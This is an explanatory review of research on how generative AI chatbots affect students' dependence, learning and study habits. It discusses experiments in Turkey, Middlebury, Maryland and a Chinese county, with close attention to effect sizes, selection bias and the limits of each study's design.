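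A student who agrees with that statement isn't necessarily dependent on chatbots. Any useful tool makes a task easier, so a student can find work harder without a chatbot and still be able to do it. To show dependence, a statement would need to distinguish "harder than with the chatbot" from "harder than it was before I started using chatbots", or from "so hard that I don't begin".

The overlap also affects the study's main results. Students who felt empowered by AI scored higher on dependence (a correlation of 0.45). But one empowerment statement was "Using AI makes me feel more capable of completing tasks", and anyone who agrees with it should logically find tasks harder without AI. Part of the correlation may therefore come from asking nearly the same question twice. Trust correlated more strongly with dependence, at 0.60.

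Liu and Hou (2026), in *Problematic reliance on generative AI among university students*, used a scale closer to the everyday meaning of dependence. Its four statements cover feeling that one uses AI too much, finding it hard to limit, finding that it gets in the way of completing tasks independently, and feeling uneasy or frustrated when it isn't available. A student who merely finds a chatbot useful has no reason to agree with most of these. Liu and Hou adapted the statements to students' learning from a scale of "generative AI addiction" among teachers, and chose a milder name because the scale can't be used to make a diagnosis.

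The 242 students in Liu and Hou's survey averaged about 3.3 out of 5, although roughly a third of them used generative AI three times a month or less. This average doesn't show that the average student has a problem, because the scale has no cut-off between healthy and unhealthy scores. For that reason, and because the students volunteered online, Liu and Hou warn against using the results to estimate how common problematic reliance is. They did divide students into higher and lower scorers for part of the analysis, but they split them at the middle of their own sample, so about half would have counted as "high" whatever their scores.

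Like the surveys on trust, these two surveys can't show what causes what, because they questioned each student only once. For example, students under more academic stress scored higher on Liu and Hou's scale. Stress may lead students to use chatbots, or students who can't work without chatbots may find their courses more stressful.

Liu and colleagues describe a "dependence paradox", in which students use AI to reduce their workload, gradually lose the ability to write and think without it, and so need it more. This claim is what makes dependence worrying, and it is the one a single survey is least able to test, because it concerns change in the same person over time. Researchers would have to follow students for months and test their unaided work as well as ask how they feel, because a student may feel dependent and still do well without the chatbot.

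### Do students who delegate learn less?

Many students worry about this themselves. After their experiment at Middlebury, Contractor and Reyes asked students how generative AI affects learning in college. In 43% of the 201 answers they could analyze, students mentioned AI taking over the work as a way in which it harms learning. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Students learn a skill mainly by doing the work that uses it.
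2. A student who delegates leaves that work to the chatbot.
3. The student doesn't make up for it by studying the answer or by using the time saved to practice.
4. Therefore, students who delegate learn less than they would have learned by doing the work themselves.

Practice matters, but students can also learn by studying solutions. Beginners in mathematics often learn well from worked examples, provided they explain the steps to themselves. A chatbot's solution can serve as a worked example, so copying it is less harmful if the student also works through it.

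Delegating work to a chatbot can remove the practice a course is meant to provide, depending on which part the student hands over. A biology student who has a chatbot format her reference list misses practice in a skill few biology courses set out to teach, but if it writes her explanation of how an enzyme works, she misses practice in the subject itself.

The claim that students don't make up for the lost work is the least certain premise. Contractor and Reyes offer a simple model in which it would often be true. A student who writes her own essay reads about the topic both to learn and to improve the essay. Once a chatbot writes the essay, reading no longer improves it, so she reads less unless she cares about the topic for its own sake. Their experiment gives this some support. Students who used ChatGPT only to do the work for them spent about a third less time reading and searching than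 those who only worked alongside it, and about 15% less time on the task overall.

Whether delegating work to a chatbot harms learning is hard to test, because nobody can observe the same student both delegating the work and doing it herself. Most studies compare students who delegate with students who don't, which introduces selection bias. A student may delegate because she finds the subject difficult, has an evening job or doesn't care about the course, and any of these could lower her exam mark even without the chatbot. She may also delegate because she already knows the material and finds the exercise tedious, in which case a simple comparison would make delegation look less harmful than it is.

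### Heavier users with lower scores

*Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 155 students in a discrete mathematics course, where much of the work is writing proofs. A random half got access to GPTutor after the first midterm exam and the rest after the second. GPTutor combines a GPT-4o chatbot, instructed to give questions and partial hints, with a separate tool that comments on proofs students have already written. Selection effects could easily make the results misleading.

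While only one group had access to AI, that group scored 2.7 points higher on homework, about 0.23 standard deviations. The advantage disappeared once everyone had access, and the groups did not differ significantly on the exams, which students took without AI.

Students who sent the chatbot more messages between the second and third exams scored lower on the third. Among students with the same confidence and the same score on the second exam, 100 more messages were associated with a score about 3 points lower. Use of the proof-review tool had no significant association with scores.

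Students who started with less confidence in their ability used both tools more, and those with lower marks on the second exam later sent the chatbot more messages. Comparing students with equal marks removes some of these differences, but the second exam can't reflect how hard a student finds the material taught after it. Struggling with that material may lead a student both to send many messages and to do badly later.

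The heavier users also had little chance to get this chatbot to write their proofs. Two coders checked 80 randomly chosen conversations and found that it never gave the answer, although some students kept pressing for it. If its users learned less, it was probably not because they copied its solutions. They may have leaned on its hints or taken solutions from another chatbot, which the course allowed outside exams. Chen and colleagues say their results don't show that chatbot use lowers scores, and suggest heavy use could instead be a sign that a student needs help.

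The comparison between the randomly chosen groups doesn't rule out harm from the chatbot either. Only the second exam allows a comparison of students with and without GPTutor, because everyone had it before the third. On the second exam, the group with access scored 2.3 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of just under 1. Chen and colleagues suggest that the proof-review tool may have offset harm from the chatbot. Testing that would require a group with only one of the two tools.

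### Seven students

The Middlebury experiment's comparison by type of use covers students who actually delegated work to ChatGPT. The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between each group and the students in the lab without AI. Students wrote the first essay with ChatGPT available and did everything else without it.

| How students used ChatGPT | Students | First essay | Essay a week later | Test the same day | Test a week later |
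|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only worked alongside it | 46 | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.34 | +0.24 |
| Did both | 20 | +0.89 | +0.25 | +0.58 | +0.28 |
| Only had it do the work | 7 | +1.50 | −0.14 | +0.29 | −0.24 |

Students who had ChatGPT do the work handed in by far the best first essays, and their advantage was gone a week later. The drop of 1.64 standard deviations is unlikely to be due to chance, but it mainly shows that the first essays weren't their own work, as AI-detection software had already suggested. They did slightly worse than students who had no AI on both the later essay and the test, but neither difference was statistically significant, so these results don't show that they learned less.

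This result depends on only seven students, 9% of the 75 who used ChatGPT among the 107 in the lab that allowed AI. The difference of −0.24 standard deviations on the later test is about 4.5 percentage points, which is less than half a question out of ten per student, or about three questions across all seven. If one or two of them had been luckier on the test, most of the difference would have disappeared.

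The group also changes depending on who or what sorts the conversations. When a language model labeled the same conversations, it put 18 students in the group that only had ChatGPT do the work. Some conversations are hard to classify, such as when a student asks for an outline and then writes from it, and with so few students, each decision matters.

Selection in this group doesn't follow the pattern in the proof course. Before the learning session, the seven students who delegated had answered 43% of the questions on their topic correctly, compared with 27% for those who only worked alongside ChatGPT and 31% in the other lab. They may have delegated because they felt they already knew enough. Contractor and Reyes adjust for these differences, but no adjustment can be very reliable with seven students, and they call the comparison descriptive.

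Other studies that compare learners by how they chose to use AI mostly agree. Contractor and Reyes cite one in which people who asked for hints scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on later unaided problems than those who asked for answers, and another in which heavy copy-pasters scored below the average of the group without AI. In a study of Chinese secondary students, the loss in exam scores was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. This agreement makes chance a less likely explanation, but it doesn't make selection less likely, because if less motivated students tend to delegate their work to AI in every course, every such study will be biased in the same direction.

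Experiments that randomly steer some students away from finished answers avoid this bias. Researchers could also test each student without the chatbot on a topic she delegated and on one she worked through. The linear algebra students changed their approach often enough to make this possible. This comparison would hold motivation and general ability constant, but students may delegate the topics they find hardest, and they would do worse on those anyway.

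## Learning: what remains without the chatbot

Performance is how well a student does a task with the chatbot available, and learning is what she gains from the task and can still use without it. Suppose two equally able students practice ten percentage problems. Ana works alone and gets five right, while Ben uses a chatbot and gets nine right. On a test the next morning, without the chatbot, Ana gets seven right and Ben gets five. The chatbot raised Ben's performance but lowered his learning, even if he could have solved only three of the problems before practicing and so did improve. Researchers who report that a chatbot harmed learning usually mean that students learned less than similar students without it, and rarely that they ended up knowing less than at the start.

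The timing of the test matters too. A student who has just read how a blockchain links its records can answer a question about it correctly ten minutes later and forget the answer by the following week. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a review of research relevant to schools, describes "desirable difficulties". These are obstacles in practice that lower students' scores at the time but help them remember the material and apply it to new problems. If a chatbot removes such obstacles, its users may do well on an immediate test and worse on a delayed one.

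### Three groups in a Turkish high school

The clearest evidence that a chatbot can raise performance while lowering learning comes from a mathematics experiment in Turkey in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published in PNAS in 2025. Nearly a thousand students in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the semester's mathematics.

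In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board. Students then worked through practice problems and took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem in concept, and both the practice and the exam counted toward students' grades. Only the practice period differed between groups. One group of classes had just the textbook and their notes, another also had a plain GPT-4 chatbot, and a third had a coaching chatbot running on the same model. The researchers assigned whole classes to the groups, largely at random. The school had already placed students at random in its ordinary classes but not in its honors classes, which the researchers left out of the main analysis.

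One practice problem was to find the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The plain chatbot's hidden instructions contained the problem and told it to tutor the student and follow her instructions carefully. If she typed "what is the answer?", it usually gave her an answer. The coaching chatbot's instructions also contained the correct answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and mistakes the teachers expected, such as taking the slope to be 2 instead of 2/3. They told it never to give the full solution. A student who had not started would first have to say what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

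| Group | Practice score | Exam score, without a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Coaching chatbot | 65% | 32% |

These scores adjust for students' earlier grades and for differences between teachers and graders. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The 17% drop is relative to the comparison group's low score and equals 5.4 points out of 100, or 0.19 SD. The data are compatible with a loss of about 1 to 10 points. A simpler, preregistered comparison of averages gives a loss of 3.5 points.

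Students with the coaching chatbot scored more than twice as high in practice as those with only the textbook, yet they did no better on the exam. The estimate rules out a gain of much more than 2 points. One reason may be that the chatbot told students whether an answer was right, so they could keep trying until it was. By the fourth session, students most often opened a conversation by proposing an answer. Bastani and colleagues plausibly interpret this as students increasingly attempting the problems themselves, but some may have been using the chatbot as an answer key.

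### Copying or misleading answers

The plain chatbot answered correctly 51% of the time when the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. Students may therefore have done worse on the exam because they learned wrong methods from it, or because they copied its answers without thinking through the problems.

Bastani and colleagues favor the copying explanation for three reasons. In every session, students most often opened conversations with the plain chatbot by pasting in the question or asking for the answer. The chatbot's arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its errors in method, though students who read the solutions should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. Students also did not do significantly worse on an exam problem when the chatbot tended to get the matching practice problem wrong through faulty reasoning.

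The last argument is the weakest, because an effect can exist without being statistically significant. The researchers' estimates imply an exam loss of about 3.5 points for a problem that the chatbot always solved correctly. Its errors in reasoning and arithmetic add roughly 2 points to the loss on a typical problem. This suggests that roughly two thirds of the harm would have remained if the chatbot had never made mistakes. But neither estimate is statistically significant by itself, so misleading answers may have mattered more or less. Newer models make fewer mistakes on school mathematics, which should raise practice scores further without removing the temptation to copy.

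Students did not notice the harm. After each exam, they rated how much they had learned and how well they had done. Those with the plain chatbot gave themselves about the same ratings as students without a chatbot, although they had scored lower. Those with the coaching chatbot rated their performance higher than students without one did, but they had not scored higher. Both groups were also willing to give up more exam time for access to a chatbot than students without one were, about two more minutes with the plain version and nearly four more with the coaching one. They would have been right to expect a chatbot to raise their score during the exam, so this willingness is weak evidence of whether they thought it had taught them anything.

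The experiment took place in one school and one subject, when chatbots were still a novelty. The exam came right after the practice, and the researchers didn't test the students again weeks later. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told the psychology news site PsyPost that they had tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering" (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). The coaching chatbot's result is therefore weak evidence against better-designed chatbots.

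### The Middlebury tests and essays

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite effect for a general chatbot. In their Vermont experiment, students from the lab that allowed ChatGPT scored higher on average than the others when they worked without it, both on the same day and a week later.

| Measure | Lab without AI | Difference in the AI lab | In SD | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the same day | 56.3% | +7.2 points | 0.28 | 0.021 |
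| Test a week later | 50.0% | +3.9 points | 0.21 | 0.068 |
| First essay, ChatGPT allowed | 5.5 out of 10 | +0.45 | 0.34 | 0.024 |
| Second essay, a week later, without AI | 4.5 out of 10 | +0.33 | 0.24 | 0.083 |

The p-value of 0.068 means that if access to ChatGPT had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about seven times in a hundred. Researchers usually want fewer than five, and the second essay's result also misses that threshold. Both delayed results are in the same direction, which is mildly reassuring, but they come from the same students, so they are not independent evidence.

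The test advantage shrank within a week by nearly half in points, but by only about a quarter in standard deviations (SD). The same-day test had five questions and the later one had ten, and scores on a very short test are more spread out because one lucky guess moves a student by 20 points. One SD was about 25 points on the first test and 18 on the second, so the 3.9-point advantage on the second test is a larger effect than the same number of points would be on the first. The drop between the two tests could be due to chance.

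The first essay measures performance, because ChatGPT could help write it. AI-detection software flagged 22 percentage points more of the text in the AI lab than in the other lab, so graders' ratings of that essay reflect both what students knew and what ChatGPT wrote. Students wrote the second essay alone, and the software found almost no AI text in either group, so its ratings reflect what students knew.

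The AI lab's advantage also shifted from organization toward evidence. In the first essay, it was largest for organization and structure, at 0.31 SD, and smaller for the use of evidence and examples, at 0.16. In the second essay, a week later, it was 0.15 for organization and 0.35 for evidence. Students who had used ChatGPT may have remembered the facts but not the neat structure it had supplied, though the estimates for single qualities are too imprecise to be sure. The figures average scores from human graders and a language model. If the model favored AI-written prose, that would inflate the result for the first essay but hardly affect the second.

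Students in both labs worked for about 33 minutes. Those who had ChatGPT spent a smaller share of that time on writing, by about 5 percentage points, and a larger share on reading and searching. More reading helps with a test on facts and concepts, so it probably explains part of the gain, along with the explanations students got from ChatGPT.

Students without AI answered 31% of a short test correctly before studying and 56% afterwards. Access to ChatGPT added 7.2 points to that gain. Contractor and Reyes compare this effect with that of human tutoring, for which an earlier review found an average gain of 0.29 SD. But that average comes from structured tutoring programs, while the Middlebury students took a test on one topic minutes after studying it, and it is much easier to raise scores on a narrow test than on a general one.

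### Permission and use

The 7.2 points measure the effect of permission, since they include the roughly 30% of students in the AI lab who never opened ChatGPT. If permission alone did nothing for them, the whole difference must come from the remaining 70%, and the effect on each of them must be larger:

$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{\text{effect of permission}}{\text{share who used it because they could}} \approx \frac{7.2}{0.70} \approx 10.3$$

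The published estimate, which adjusts for students' characteristics, is 10.4 points, or 0.41 SD. A week later, the effect on users was 5.5 points.

Dividing by the share of users avoids the selection bias of comparing users directly with non-users, because the calculation still starts from the difference between two randomly chosen labs. It assumes that an unused ChatGPT window has no effect on the student, which seems safe. The 10.4-point result applies only to students who use AI when allowed. In this experiment, those were more often students who already used AI a lot for their studies, and the result does not show how much the others would have gained from trying it.

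A student deciding whether to use ChatGPT for a similar task would care about the effect of using it. The effect of allowing it is more relevant to a college deciding on a policy, because the college can hardly make students use it.

### Rule-breaking on the first test

Students were not allowed to use the internet or AI during the tests, but some did on the same-day test, mostly in the lab that had allowed AI. Proctors caught about 3% of students in the lab without AI and about 6 percentage points more in the AI lab. A week later, 1% of the students without AI said they had used something unauthorized, and the figure for the AI lab was about 10 points higher. Contractor and Reyes don't say why, but students in the AI lab had ChatGPT logged in on their computers and had just spent half an hour in a room where they were allowed to use it.

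Students who broke the rules scored 16 to 22 points higher than those who didn't. Multiplying that gap by the extra rule-breaking in the AI lab gives a contribution of 1.2 points (17% of the 7.2 points) based on the proctors' counts, or 1.6 points (22%) based on students' own admissions.

Excluding the students whom proctors caught breaking the rules lowers the effect from 0.28 to 0.24 SD, and excluding those who admitted it lowers it to 0.15 SD, about half the original. But these exclusions also make the labs less comparable, because most of the excluded students were in the AI lab. If they were strong students who would have scored well anyway, removing them makes the AI lab look weaker than it was. The true effect on the day is probably somewhat below 0.28 SD.

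On the later test, proctors caught nobody breaking the rules and nobody admitted to it, so its 3.9-point gain doesn't have this problem. If rule-breaking accounted for 1.6 points of the 7.2-point gain on the same-day test, the real gain that day was 5.6 points, and students kept about 70% of it for a week instead of 54%.

### Fourteen other trials

To see whether their result was unusual, Contractor and Reyes collected other randomized experiments in which students had an AI tool while learning and then took an unaided test. Fourteen trials met their criteria of at least 50 participants and a comparison group without AI. The average effect was 0.19 SD (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), excluding their own estimates of 0.28 and 0.21.

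They used a random-effects average, which assumes that the true effect differs from trial to trial and estimates the mean of those effects. The interval from 0.08 to 0.29 therefore describes the average effect. The gain in a particular course could fall well outside it, as the results of some single trials in this selection do.

| Students | What the AI group used | What the others used | Effect on an unaided test |
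|---|---|---|---|
| 187 dental students, China | ChatGPT and videos for a week | The same videos | +0.67 SD |
| 110 medical students, China | ChatGPT for a week's review | Ordinary internet resources | +0.40 SD |
| 334 university students, Berlin | GPT-4 tutor with two textbook excerpts | The excerpts alone | +0.34 SD |
| 77 medical interns, China | ChatGPT in two weeks of teaching | Bedside teaching, same cases and instructors | −0.07 SD |
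| Turkish high school students | Plain GPT-4 chatbot | Textbook and notes | −0.19 SD |

Both groups of interns scored near the top of their exam, leaving little room for either to do better. The dental students took a practical exam in virtual reality, which is very different from a written test.

The average counts each trial once, even if the trial tested several chatbots. The Turkish experiment therefore contributes a single figure close to zero, which combines a loss with the plain chatbot and a near-zero result with the coaching one. Because this combines harmful and helpful versions, the pooled average can't show whether a particular kind of chatbot helps.

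Pooled averages in this field also deserve suspicion. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports that an audit of research syntheses on AI in education found serious flaws that peer review had missed. Contractor and Reyes set stricter inclusion criteria than a synthesis that accepts any chatbot study, and their collection includes several trials that found no gain. It may still overstate the gains if researchers are slower to publish disappointing trials.

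Good evidence is scarce but growing. By October 2025, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University had collected 818 papers on AI relevant to schools, of which only 20 supported causal conclusions. The 14 that concerned students mostly found gains while students had the AI tool and mixed results once it was gone. In their November 2026 update for Stanford's AI Hub for Education, Walker, Fesler and colleagues count 52 papers that support causal conclusions, including studies of tools for teachers as well as for students. Five of the new student studies come from American schools, where the earlier review had found none.

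### Why results differ

The size of an effect depends on what the comparison group does. A 2025 experiment by Greg Kestin and colleagues in a university physics course compared an AI tutor with active learning in class, where students work on problems and discuss them instead of only listening. The paper, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, makes a stronger claim than if it had compared the tutor with a textbook, because the students in class also had a teacher and one another. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) describes the tutor as research-designed, so the result is little evidence of what students would learn from ordinary ChatGPT.

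Contractor and Reyes leave this experiment out of their average because it had no comparison group learning the same material in the usual way, without a teacher's active lesson. They also leave out a British trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). The trial compared Google's LearnLM, a model adapted for teaching, with pre-written hints and human tutors on a mathematics platform for schools. Human tutors checked LearnLM's messages before students saw them. An AI tutor that matched a good human tutor would show an effect of zero in such a trial, which most schools would welcome, but an effect of zero against an unhelpful worksheet would be a failure.

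Study time is another source of disagreement, because a chatbot can change both how much a student learns per minute and how many minutes she spends. In the Middlebury experiment, study time was nearly fixed, so the results concern learning per minute. Kestin's physics students could choose how long to work with the tutor, so their result combines both effects.

In the Middlebury study, stopping a few minutes early, as students can at home, might have cancelled the gain from AI. A week after the session, students without AI scored about 19 points higher than they had at the start, and those in the AI lab about 23 points higher, a gain 20% larger. If learning grew in proportion to time, students with ChatGPT would have needed about 29 of the 35 minutes to match the others, so stopping more than six minutes early would have left them behind. This is only an illustration, because learning rarely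 grows in a straight line and the tests before and after had different questions. But *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a 2026 analysis of logs from McGraw Hill's mathematics platform ALEKS, suggests the risk is real. It reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they built by solving them.

The type of chatbot alone can't explain why results differ. Plain GPT-4 lowered exam scores in Turkey, while ChatGPT running on a similar model raised test scores in Vermont. The task probably matters more. The Turkish students had practice problems with definite answers, and copying an answer meant missing practice they needed for the exam. The Vermont students had to learn about a topic and were tested on facts and concepts. They could pick these up by reading ChatGPT's explanations, even if they let it improve their essays.

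The students also used the chatbots differently. In Turkey, students asked for the answer or just copied in the question in most conversations with the plain chatbot, while most of the Vermont users asked ChatGPT for explanations. The Vermont students were older and had chosen a selective college. Both groups knew they would take a test at the end and had something to gain from a good score. Nobody has yet given the same students both kinds of task with the same chatbot, which would separate the effect of the task from that of the student.

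Finally, trials differ in length, and most are short. In a trial from Contractor and Reyes's collection, 69 children and teenagers aged 10 to 17 spent ten sessions learning to program in Python, some of them with Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code. During training, those with Codex did far better, by 1.67 SD. On an immediate test without it, the groups scored about the same. A week later, the Codex group was 0.41 SD ahead on a test of changing existing code, a borderline significant difference. The measured benefit therefore depended on when the trial stopped.

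The gain sometimes persists with longer use in ordinary lessons. Over eight weeks in Sierra Leone, 48 mathematics classes either used a guided version of Google's Gemini in half of their lessons or continued as usual, and the Gemini classes scored 0.26 SD higher on an unaided test. In Nigeria, secondary students who practiced English with Microsoft's Copilot in teacher-guided sessions after school gained 0.21 SD on their regular exam, although some of that may have come from the teachers and the extra hours. In both countries, scheduled lessons with a teacher in the room kept students working even if the chatbot had already given them an answer.

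## Displacement: what students stop doing

The lessons in Sierra Leone and Nigeria set aside time for the chatbot. Most students use chatbots in their own study time, which leaves less time for other activities, such as reading the chapter, trying the exercise or asking a classmate. Displacement is the loss of those activities to chatbot use.

Cognitive offloading differs from displacement in that it happens within a task. A chemistry student who has a chatbot convert the units in her lab report has offloaded the arithmetic. If she still writes the report and goes to her study group, the chatbot has displaced nothing. Her classmate asks only for hints and works every problem himself, so he offloads very little. But he no longer opens the textbook, and he has dropped the study group because the chatbot answers his questions the night before it meets. Offloading and displacement often occur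 together, as when a student has a chatbot do a whole problem set and so hands over the thinking and loses the hour of practice.

Some displacement is harmless, such as when a student asks a chatbot for a deadline instead of searching three web pages for it. Whether displacement does harm depends on what the lost activity taught and how the student uses the time saved. Interaction logs can't show either, because they record only chatbot use. Researchers need records of students' other activities and a comparison group without the chatbot.

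Short laboratory experiments give mixed evidence. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment at the University of Nottingham, 572 students had a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto and then about 20 minutes for practice questions. Students with ChatGPT attempted fewer questions than those who could only browse the web, yet did about as well on an unaided exam. In the Berlin experiment with 334 students, *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) found no drop in reading effort, and students with unrestricted access to the tutor did better than those who first had to read on their own. But nobody can skip a lecture or a study group during a lab session, so these experiments miss most of what a chatbot could displace.

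### A course chatbot at Maryland

The University of Maryland built a course chatbot called the Virtual Study Assistant. Before the university offered it to all 40,000 students, the provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked the education researcher Jing Liu to study its effects (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) describes the resulting trial, which ran in autumn 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in subjects from the humanities to the sciences. Rice is one of the paper's authors.

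The researchers randomly assigned instructors, not students, either to get the chatbot for their classes or to teach as usual. They did this within groups of instructors who taught the same or similar courses. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor had chosen from the course website. By default it answered questions directly, but instructors could switch it to a tutoring mode that guided students toward the answer.

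Students in sections with the chatbot ended up with lower grades and were much less active on the course website.

| Outcome | Difference in sections with the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Final grade, sections of the same course | −0.37 SD |
| Final grade, all courses | −0.29 SD |
| Page views, sections of the same course | −0.37 SD |
| Days active, sections of the same course | −0.51 SD |
| Participation, sections of the same course | −0.90 SD |

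A drop of 0.37 SD moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile, and a drop of 0.90 SD to about the 18th. The grade result for all courses is statistically significant only at the looser 10% level. Homework scores were unchanged or lower. The estimated loss in final grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students, whose parents did not go to college, as for other students.

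The fall in page views is unsurprising, since students can ask the chatbot when an assignment is due without opening the page. The fall in participation is more worrying because participation includes discussion replies, submitted assignments and quizzes, which the chatbot was not meant to replace.

Liu and colleagues also sorted students' requests to the chatbot. About 74% were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. The researchers see this as mostly passive use, but note that the categories don't directly measure offloading. The largest category includes both "why does this reaction need a catalyst?" and "give me the answer to question 3", so it doesn't show whether a student wanted to understand the material or just finish the work.

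### Lower grades among students who never used it

Only about 15% of the students with access ever used the chatbot, and about 40% of those had a single session. Dividing the effect of access by the share of users, as with the Middlebury results, gives 0.29 / 0.15, or about 1.9 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. The same calculation for participation gives about 6 SD. A few questions to a chatbot can't plausibly do that much harm, so most of the difference must have another cause. According to the University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, a notice for instructors, the findings held even for students who had access but didn't use it.

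In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, education professor Bartanen (2026) takes this as reason enough to dismiss the findings. He praises the study's design but calls many of the paper's main claims unsupported or wrong. He would have expected so little use to have no effect. If the effect is real, he adds, giving instructors the chatbot must have changed students' results in some way other than through the chatbot itself.

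Students who see an AI tutor on the course page may conclude that AI is acceptable in the course and use ChatGPT more often. That would be displacement, but by a tool the university doesn't run and whose conversations the Maryland logs don't cover. Instructors who expect the chatbot to answer questions may also set fewer discussions or quizzes, and students would then participate less because there was less to take part in.

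The difference may also reflect which instructors happened to get the chatbot. The trial had 2,379 students but randomized only 30 instructors. Instructors differ in how strictly they grade and how many quizzes they set, and 15 in each group are too few for such differences to cancel out reliably. If instructors' average grades varied with a standard deviation of 0.4 student SDs, two random groups of 15 would differ by 0.29 student SDs or more about one time in twenty, even without a chatbot. Randomizing within groups of similar courses reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and the comparison restricted to sections of the same course involves even fewer instructors.

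The outcome measures also have weaknesses. Final grades depend partly on instructors' judgement, and the instructors knew whether their students had the chatbot. Grades also usually include quizzes and assignments, so a student who skips them loses marks even if she learns the material from a book. The lower grades and lower participation may therefore be partly the same finding. Website activity is also a poor measure of effort. It undercounts the work of a student who downloads all the slides in September and studies them on paper, and overcounts that of a student who leaves a page open and clicks around.

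The October 2026 version of *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, by Liu and colleagues, concludes that a tutor "may displace" students' engagement with existing activities. The version for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference uses "may reduce", which fits the data better because the trial found less activity but did not find what students did instead. Rice told Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, that the university had no "clear findings" from the study and was holding off on a wider release.

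The trial is better evidence that students ignore an optional chatbot than that such a chatbot lowers grades. Barshay reports that low use is common in educational software, and that by one rule of thumb about 5% of students use a product as its makers intend. In another study by Liu, half of 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona solved at least two problems a week on a mathematics site with an AI tutor. Their teachers had assigned the problems, so using the tutor didn't compete with their coursework. Those students scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students who used the site less or not at all, though they may simply have been more interested in mathematics.

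### Homework in a Chinese county

Evidence of displacement is stronger where the chatbot takes over a weekly task that researchers can time. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China for 30 months, up to June 2025. The students chose their own chatbots, most often Doubao and DeepSeek. The share who had started using AI rose from almost none in 2022 to about 80%.

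The local education bureau supplied scores for weekly homework and for monthly exams, which students take without books or devices. Students collected and submitted their homework on a digital platform that recorded the times, so the researchers could estimate how long each assignment took. In a June 2025 survey, students reported the month they first used AI.

Students were not randomly assigned to use AI or to start at a particular time, so the researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed over the same period. In this invented example, 100 is the average exam score of students who had not started using AI.

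| | December | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who started using AI in January | 104 | 86 | −18 |
| Students who never used AI | 100 | 102 | +2 |

Someone who looked only at the June scores would put the effect of AI at 86 − 102 = −16 points, and would miss that the first group had started 4 points ahead. Someone who looked only at the first group would put it at −18, and would miss that other students' scores rose by 2, perhaps because the June paper was easier. Difference-in-differences corrects for both:

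$$\text{effect} = (86 - 104) - (102 - 100) = -18 - 2 = -20$$

Students started using AI in different months, so Strömberg and colleagues made this comparison separately for each starting month and then averaged the results. The comparison group was always students who had not used AI by June 2025.

Six months or more after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher than they would otherwise have been, and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45. But their monthly exam scores were 20% lower. The loss was small in the first month and grew for about half a year, probably because students needed time to learn to get their homework done with AI and because gaps in their knowledge added up.

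On the entrance exams, which cover several years of material, the loss took about two years to reach its full size of 24% for high school and 18% for university. This result is less certain because the data include each student's entrance-exam scores only once or twice, and because the two-year figures depend on the small minority who had started using AI by mid-2023.

### Checking the assumptions

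Difference-in-differences removes fixed differences between the groups, such as ability, and changes that affect everyone, such as a hard exam. It assumes parallel trends, which means that without AI, the average scores of students who started using it and of similar students who never did would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups' scores changed similarly beforehand. Here they did, with the two groups' average exam scores within about 0.2% of each other in the ten months before students started using AI.

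The starting dates are less reliable because students gave them from memory, up to two and a half years later, although teachers had told them to check when they had registered with each app. Scores did not begin to fall before the reported start, as they should have if students tended to name a month that was too late. However, a student whose marks collapsed in spring might wrongly remember starting AI just before that, which would produce a sharp drop after the reported date even if AI had nothing to do with it. Checking the registration date prevents this mistake, but the researchers couldn't see who checked. Students may also have hidden their AI use, since the survey reached them through their teachers. Counting hidden users as non-users would lower the scores of the group without AI and lead the researchers to underestimate the loss.

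A student may have fallen ill, lost interest in school or got her first smartphone, with games to play on it, just when she started using AI, and any of these could also lower her marks. Strömberg and colleagues therefore looked for equally large drops among students who had not started using AI, many of whom must also have fallen ill or got a phone during those months. Only five of them lost more than 20% over six months. Other events could still explain part of the average loss, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

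Finally, AI users could have affected their classmates' scores. If half a class does badly, the teacher may set easier exams, which would raise the scores of students without AI. The researchers therefore looked at county-wide exams, which have the same questions at every school, and found a similar loss of about 23%. Students without AI also did no better or worse in classes where more of their classmates used it.

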